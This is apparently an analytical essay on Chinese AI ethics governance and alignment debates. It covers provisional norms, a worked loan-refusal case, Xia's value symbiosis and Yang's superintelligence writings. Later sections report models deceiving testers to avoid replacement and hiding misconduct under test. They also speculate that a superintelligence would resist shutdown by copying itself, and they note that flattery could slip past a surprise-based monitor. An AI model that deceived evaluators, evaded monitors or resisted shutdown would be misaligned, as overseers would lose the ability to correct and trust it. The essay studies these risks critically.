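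Better procedure does not change the incentives, however. According to the introduction to the translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the draft measures required committees to confirm that a technology would neither endanger lives nor undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee with those instructions would find it hard to object to a surveillance system that the police have ordered. None of Duan's strategies reduces what a company earns from such an order. Openness would help most, if outsiders could read and contest a committee's reasons.

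The fourth strategy is public literacy, and the 2026 measures also promote education to raise the public's ethical awareness. Wang Shuo gives a reason to think such education necessary. An analysis of social media after the gene-editing scandal found that, while officials and elites condemned He Jiankui, part of the public thought it more important for China to get ahead than to follow international ethical standards. Many people also based their arguments on American films. But a literacy campaign can teach people merely to trust a technology, and it would contribute to the collective judgement on which Duan relies only if it taught them to question it.

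The principle of proportionality, which comes from law, holds that a restriction should serve its purpose and be no harsher than necessary, and that its burdens should not outweigh its benefits. The 2026 measures partly reflect this principle in their simplified procedure and their help for small firms, which could not afford the compliance work that a large platform can.

### Firm boundaries and provisional norms

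Proportionality fits awkwardly with ethical boundaries, because a boundary forbids the weighing of costs and benefits that proportionality requires. More fundamentally, it is hard to see how any boundary can be firm if all ethical norms are provisional working assumptions. Duan's abstract recommends both and doesn't explain how they fit together.

They can fit together if people must obey a norm as it stands while those entitled to amend it treat it as provisional. The 14-day rule, which bars scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory for longer than two weeks, works this way. Wang Shuo mentions the calls to relax it. A laboratory that agrees with those calls may join them, but it must still obey the current limit.

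Other Chinese writers combine firmness and flexibility in similar ways. Guo Li and Shang Bowen propose a "rigid bottom line" with "flexible boundaries" for financial technology. Ma Jie, in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, borrows the philosophical method of reflective equilibrium, in which reviewers adjust their judgements, principles and background theories to one another. This method still requires some judgements stable enough to start from. Liu Yidong (2024), in *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology*, values bottom lines most where there is no consensus, because they end discussions that would otherwise never reach a decision. Such indecision is a problem for Duan, since a group that keeps updating its norms may always have a reason to wait.

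Governments still have to decide where to draw boundaries, and one sensible test is whether people can undo a mistake. Provisional norms depend on learning from error. That works for loans, because a bank can reconsider a refusal, but nobody can recall an edited gene once several generations have inherited it. The same reasoning therefore supports a few firm norms for mistakes that can't be undone. But reversibility can't be the only test, because it would be wrong for a state to run an ethnic profiling system even if it could easily switch it off.

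### One loan application

Duan wrote about the financial industry in 《走向负责任和可问责的金融大模型伦理治理》 ("Towards Ethical Governance of a Responsible and Accountable Financial Big Model"), the opening article in a 2024 issue of 智能社会研究. Financial large models are large AI models that banks and other financial firms use for tasks such as assessing risk. The following case illustrates Duan's principles but does not come from the article.

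A shopkeeper applies to a bank for a loan of 100,000 yuan. The bank's model uses the shop's accounts to estimate a 14% chance of default. The bank earns 8% of the loan if the shopkeeper repays and loses 60% of it if the shopkeeper defaults, so its expected return per yuan lent is 0.08(1 − *p*) − 0.6*p*, or 0.08 − 0.68*p*, where *p* is the probability of default. The bank breaks even when *p* is about 11.8%. At 14% it expects to lose 1,520 yuan, so it refuses the loan.

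The accounts show two months without income, when the shop was shut for roof repairs, and the model treated the gap as a sign of a failing business. A responsible bank would have checked for such errors before using the model. The 2026 measures similarly require reviewers to consider how developers select training data, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

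The shopkeeper can appeal only if the bank gives a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "no income in March and April" rather than "insufficient score." The shopkeeper can then send in the roofer's invoice, and an employee with the authority to overrule the model corrects the record. The estimate falls to 9%, the bank now expects to gain 1,880 yuan, and it approves the loan.

Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios*, attribute the difficulty of giving such explanations to complex algorithms, hidden bias in data, a mismatch between what modellers and regulators want, and updates that make earlier explanations invalid. Updates matter particularly for appeals. If the bank replaces its model before hearing an appeal, it may end up using the new model to explain a decision the old one made, so it has to keep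 the old version and the data used. Accountability also requires the bank to say in advance who is responsible for each of the training data, the cut-off and the appeal, because otherwise each department can blame the model.

The appeal corrects only one file. If the model misreads every temporary closure, the bank also has to find the other affected shopkeepers, including those who never complained, and a regulator has to ask which other lenders use the same model. Cheng Xuejun (2024), in *生成式AI下超大金融服务平台滥用算法权力的风险规制*, sees a similar danger in very large financial platforms, whose use of generative AI could lead to monopoly, control over users and instability across the financial system.

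The present rules would help the shopkeeper only a little. A lending model doesn't clearly fall into any of the three kinds of system that need an expert check, since a refused loan seldom threatens anyone's safety or health. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or trading habits (Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). They might cover an unfair interest rate, but they were not written to address mistaken loan refusals.

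### Finding out whether governance works

Wang Shuo argues that Chinese research on the ethics of science and technology has become conceptually blurred and that its abstract arguments give too little guidance to practice. He doesn't mention Duan or seem to have had him in mind, but both criticisms are relevant to the 2025 paper.

Wang distinguishes professional ethics within science, the ethics of particular technologies, and a social ethics for an age that technology shapes as a whole. Duan's strategies cover all three. A boundary for inquiry binds scientists, a threshold usually applies to a technology, and public literacy concerns everybody. An ethics committee that has to reduce "deep-seated ethical risk" could reasonably ask which of these it is responsible for. Wang agrees with Duan that technology is reshaping the social order, so the criticism is about precision. The loan example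 suggests a remedy: state each structural risk as something a regulator could count, such as the number of good borrowers whom every lender refuses.

Wang's call for empirical methods is harder to meet through philosophy alone. He notes that organisations around the world published more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, but that practical results have been slow. He recommends surveys, case studies, analysis of large datasets and experimental simulations, and points to Chinese studies of how algorithms control the work of food-delivery riders. China could gather such evidence through the pilot of AI ethics review it began in selected provinces in May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) describes the pilot as a search for practical approaches.

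Appeals show why the evidence matters, because counting only successful appeals can miss most wrong refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 appeal and 10 win. The bank could report that it had wrongly refused 1%. Auditors then take a random 100 of the 980 who did not appeal, apply the same standard and find 15 wrong refusals. That implies about 147 wrong refusals among the 980 and 157 in all, nearly sixteen times the bank's figure.

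## Whether the problem lies in the machine or in society

An auditor can find a bank's wrong loan refusals by checking a sample, because a lending model does not hide them. Other AI systems might hide their errors, which is one reason for value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values or intentions. Duan looks for the main dangers in the society around the system, while alignment researchers look for them in the system itself. The philosophers Xia Yonghong and Yang Qingfeng worry about what the machine may become. No published debate between Duan and any of these writers is known, so these contrasts are inferred from their writings.

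In *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) set four goals for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They divide the work into forward alignment, which trains a system to behave well, and backward alignment, which checks whether it does and governs it accordingly. Alignment in this sense already includes institutions, but mainly as a means of making the machine behave well.

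In a *People's Daily* interview, which China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted in English, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the strongest argument for starting with the machine. He sees the core risk of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect, as alignment failing and people losing control. Even a small difference between the AI's aims and human values could become catastrophic once the AI's abilities magnify it.

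For example, suppose a system scores possible plans correctly except for one in a million, a disastrous plan that it mistakenly scores higher than any good one. If the system considers 100 plans, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of encountering such a plan. A system with the same scoring error that considers ten million plans will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Duan's work suggests two replies. First, the lending model could do exactly what each of the five banks that bought it wanted, and good borrowers it rejected would still be unable to get a loan from any of them. Second, deep technologization changes the values that AI is supposed to be aligned with. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call one version of this "reverse value alignment", in which values pass from AI to people, beginning with deception and ending in "reverse colonisation". For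 example, a chatbot trained on its users' approval could score better every year because its users had come to approve of whatever it usually told them.

### What Duan has written about alignment

Duan has written little on alignment and does not appear to have discussed superintelligence or loss of control at length. The closest Duan comes to these topics is a paper on lifelong creativity with Yu Meng (2024). They take up the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's objection that AI systems do not know what they are talking about, and conclude that the purpose of alignment is to calibrate a system's creativity to the world it represents. This is an unusual definition. A system could represent the world accurately, including what people want, and still aim at something else.

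The paper also mentions an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI's abilities. Duan and Yu think the critical point will come if generative AI learns to make and change its own rules. They think this prospect raises the potential risk to an unprecedented level, but they don't say what anyone should do about it. They see AI becoming a creative agent with some independence, but compare today's systems to a baby that still needs people to set its goals and values. They write that letting AI create on its own will not be difficult once people have screened out the possible ethical risks, though an alignment researcher would answer that the screening is the difficult part.

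Duan and Yu call the cultivation of human creativity a social choice that people shouldn't leave to technology or a technical fix. They are not discussing alignment there, but preferring social choices to technical fixes is typical of Duan. It also fits the advice in Duan's paper on AGI to spend less time dreading harm from AI.

### Value symbiosis

Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that discussions of alignment treat two different failures as one. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, enchanted brooms fetch water until the house floods, because the apprentice has forgotten the spell that stops them. Xia thinks the brooms are too stupid, since any sensible person knows that a request for water includes an unspoken request not to flood the house. A superintelligence would understand the unspoken request but might prefer its own aims.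 Xia uses "value alignment" only for the problem of the stupid machine and calls the other problem "value symbiosis".

Xia argues that the usual methods can't fix the stupidity. Engineers either represent human values inside the machine, as rules or as patterns learned from labelled examples, or reward and punish its behaviour. Both approaches run into the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's problem of common sense. Much of common sense is skill that nobody has written down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, and a machine also has to identify which of countless facts matter at a given moment. Xia borrows an example from Daniel Dennett in which a robot must fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the trolley that carries both the battery and the bomb. An improved robot is still working out every consequence of moving the trolley, down to the effect on the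 colour of the room, when the bomb explodes. A third is still sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

People escape this paralysis because they have bodies with needs, so some things matter to them. Xia therefore thinks that a machine will grasp what matters only if it has a vulnerable body and forms its own values. Those values could be hostile, so Xia proposes two design principles to prevent that. Under mutual benefit, each side does well because the other does. For instance, machines could prefer deserts to the sunny fields that people like, and depend on people for electricity. Under mutual recognition, each side also values the other for its own sake. Xia adds this principle because shared material interests have not stopped people from fighting many wars over religion and ideology.

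Xia's diagnosis was open to dispute from the start. On the day in March 2024 when one journal received Xia's paper, another received a paper in which Duan and Yu judged that large models had partly solved the problem of world knowledge. Models without bodies now follow many unspoken instructions, but some still misbehave. Zeng cites research in which leading language models used deception to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. Xia's second problem may therefore arise well before machines have vulnerable bodies.

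The principle of mutual benefit has a further weakness. Xia warns against letting a superintelligence control all production or become more general than people, because it would then no longer need them. But a machine less general than a person is hardly a superintelligence, and someone would have to make every developer keep to that limit, so Xia's proposal depends on the kind of institution that Duan writes about.

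*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment*, a 2026 reply, argues that symbiosis cannot replace top-down design and belongs within alignment. For example, though the reply does not use this case, an engineer who gives a machine a taste for deserts has already chosen one of its values. The reply proposes a "meta-value norm", a rule about how to hold all other values. It judges an aim by whether everyone could adopt it in a way that lets humans and machines live together. Any particular aim remains incomplete and open to revision, but whoever revises it must give the fullest possible reasons.

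This resembles Duan's provisional norms, with a fixed criterion added above them. It makes alignment more flexible and answers Xia's complaint that alignment imposes one set of values on everybody. But somebody still has to judge the reasons, and a system that argued better than its judges could persuade them to accept a revision they should reject. Xia declined to choose between the two approaches, arguing that they suit different stages of technology, and so might accept much of the reply.

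### Superintelligence as a break

Yang Qingfeng, one of Duan's co-authors on the 2021 book about technology, denies that superintelligence is simply the next stage of present AI. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. Yang finds a technological break when a tool becomes an agent, and a philosophical one when that agent becomes a knower whose experience no longer comes from a human body. The last break, an ontological one, concerns what it is to exist. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had written of an "upgrade of being", and Yang thinks superintelligence would bring a "leap".

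Yang's clearest example is switching a machine off. People can throw away a hammer without explaining themselves to it, but Yang imagines that a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of the decision. For Yang, the best outcome would be a machine that takes humanity as its highest end and switches itself off. Yang presents this as philosophical speculation about a possible future and does not try to prove that superintelligence can exist.

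If Yang is right, experience with lending models and care robots may be a poor guide to what comes later, which is a serious problem for any approach that learns as it goes. Yang also suggests that people may have to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. This is much less convincing, because an agent that might copy itself to escape shutdown deserves less trust than a hammer. Elsewhere Yang is more practical. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) holds that superalignment, the attempt to align systems more capable than people, has a solid logical foundation.

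The 2026 Fudan report on superintelligence develops Yang's view into a scheme of governance. Duan was one of the report's nine expert advisers but not one of its twelve writers, according to *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), an announcement by CGAIG, the Fudan centre that published the report. The report's claims therefore belong to Yang and the other writers, and Duan's role is no evidence that he agreed with them.

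Yang and colleagues describe the danger as "spherical risk", after Peter Sloterdijk's theory that people always live inside shared spaces, from a couple's intimacy to a nation. A person and an AI system form such a space, and the danger grows within it. They propose an "intelligent contract" between people and machines, with a monitor that compares a live model with a reference model. For each piece of text, the monitor measures how badly each model predicted it, and adds up the differences:

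*F* = Σ (*L*<sub>live</sub> − *L*<sub>reference</sub>)

Here *L* is the negative log-likelihood, which is larger when the model assigns the text a lower probability. If *F* passes a threshold that people have set, an audit begins. When duties conflict, such as entering a home to save someone and staying out to protect privacy, the system marks the conflict as "both" (true and false) and waits for a human committee.

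The scheme keeps the final decision with people, but surprise is a poor measure of wrongdoing. Flattery and familiar lies are easy to predict, so a manipulative model might never trigger an audit. The committee may also meet too late to save the person in the house.

### Aims that nobody chose

Duan's five strategies govern research, institutions and uses. They could be enough if training reliably gave systems the aims their developers intended, because the remaining question would be who used the systems and for what. Whether trained values carry over to new situations therefore matters a good deal to Duan's approach.

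The deception that Zeng describes is a reason for doubt, because the developers presumably did not want it. Good test scores do not remove the doubt, since training on cases like those in a test can raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. None of this shows how often training fails, and a model that deceives its testers once need not have a lasting hidden aim.

Still, a system may not have the aims its developer intended, and better procedure alone won't solve this problem for ethics committees. Suppose a committee watches a system complete 3,000 tasks without a failure. If later tasks are like those in the test, the committee can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But if the system can distinguish a test from real use, as in the research Zeng cites, the clean record is almost no evidence of how it will behave in real use.

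A 2025 case gives more support to Duan's side. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August of that year and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues write that the chatbot drew Gavalas away from the real world with a story of true love, and they blame the relationship between the two more than a technical fault or Gavalas's psychology. They present the story as settled fact, although the claims in a lawsuit are allegations.

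If their account is right, the harm built up over weeks of ordinary use of a consumer product, and explaining it doesn't require a secret plan by the machine. A company could make organisational changes to look for that pattern and bring in a human being. But one death is not enough to establish how common such harm is or what caused it. The case also doesn't count against alignment, because a well-aligned chatbot would not have encouraged the delusion.

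On this first disagreement, the alignment researchers have the stronger argument about what reviewers need to know. Governing institutions and uses is not enough when nobody can tell what a system is aiming at. Duan's approach is still needed to settle who may release such a system and who is accountable for the release.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Provisional norms work badly for mistakes that people can't undo, and a run of good luck can lead regulators to relax the norms too soon. Suppose each trial of a highly autonomous system carries a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control. The chance of completing 30 trials without losing control is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. A regulator could easily see 30 clean trials, conclude that the rules were too strict and relax them, even though the risk hadn't changed. The chance of losing control within 100 trials is about 63%.

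Duan could reply that experience includes warnings as well as disasters. If a model deceives its testers to avoid being replaced, people have a reason to tighten the norm before anyone is hurt. This is a good reply, but it works only if regulators decide in advance which warnings will stop the work. Otherwise, a company that has already spent billions will find it easy to treat each warning as an exception. Provisional norms also share a weakness with testing, because people get fewer warnings when a system hides its misconduct.

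Duan's firm boundaries for research could include such a stopping rule, but the abstract of Duan's 2025 paper does not propose one. Duan and Yu's remark about screening out ethical risks before letting AI create on its own might also supply a very strict rule. But if norms are always provisional, the screening is never complete, and somebody still has to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

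Xia describes a similar predicament as an "innovation–risk spiral", in which the solution to each problem creates another. Xia says society must either halt innovation or press ahead and adjust to the risks, and that hesitating will not help. But delay can help when it gives people time to learn from warnings. A statement launched in October 2025 calling for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence had more than 130,000 signatures by the following February. Such a pause would give people a chance to revise a norm before making an irreversible mistake. It would need inspectors who could tell whether laboratories in other countries were obeying it.
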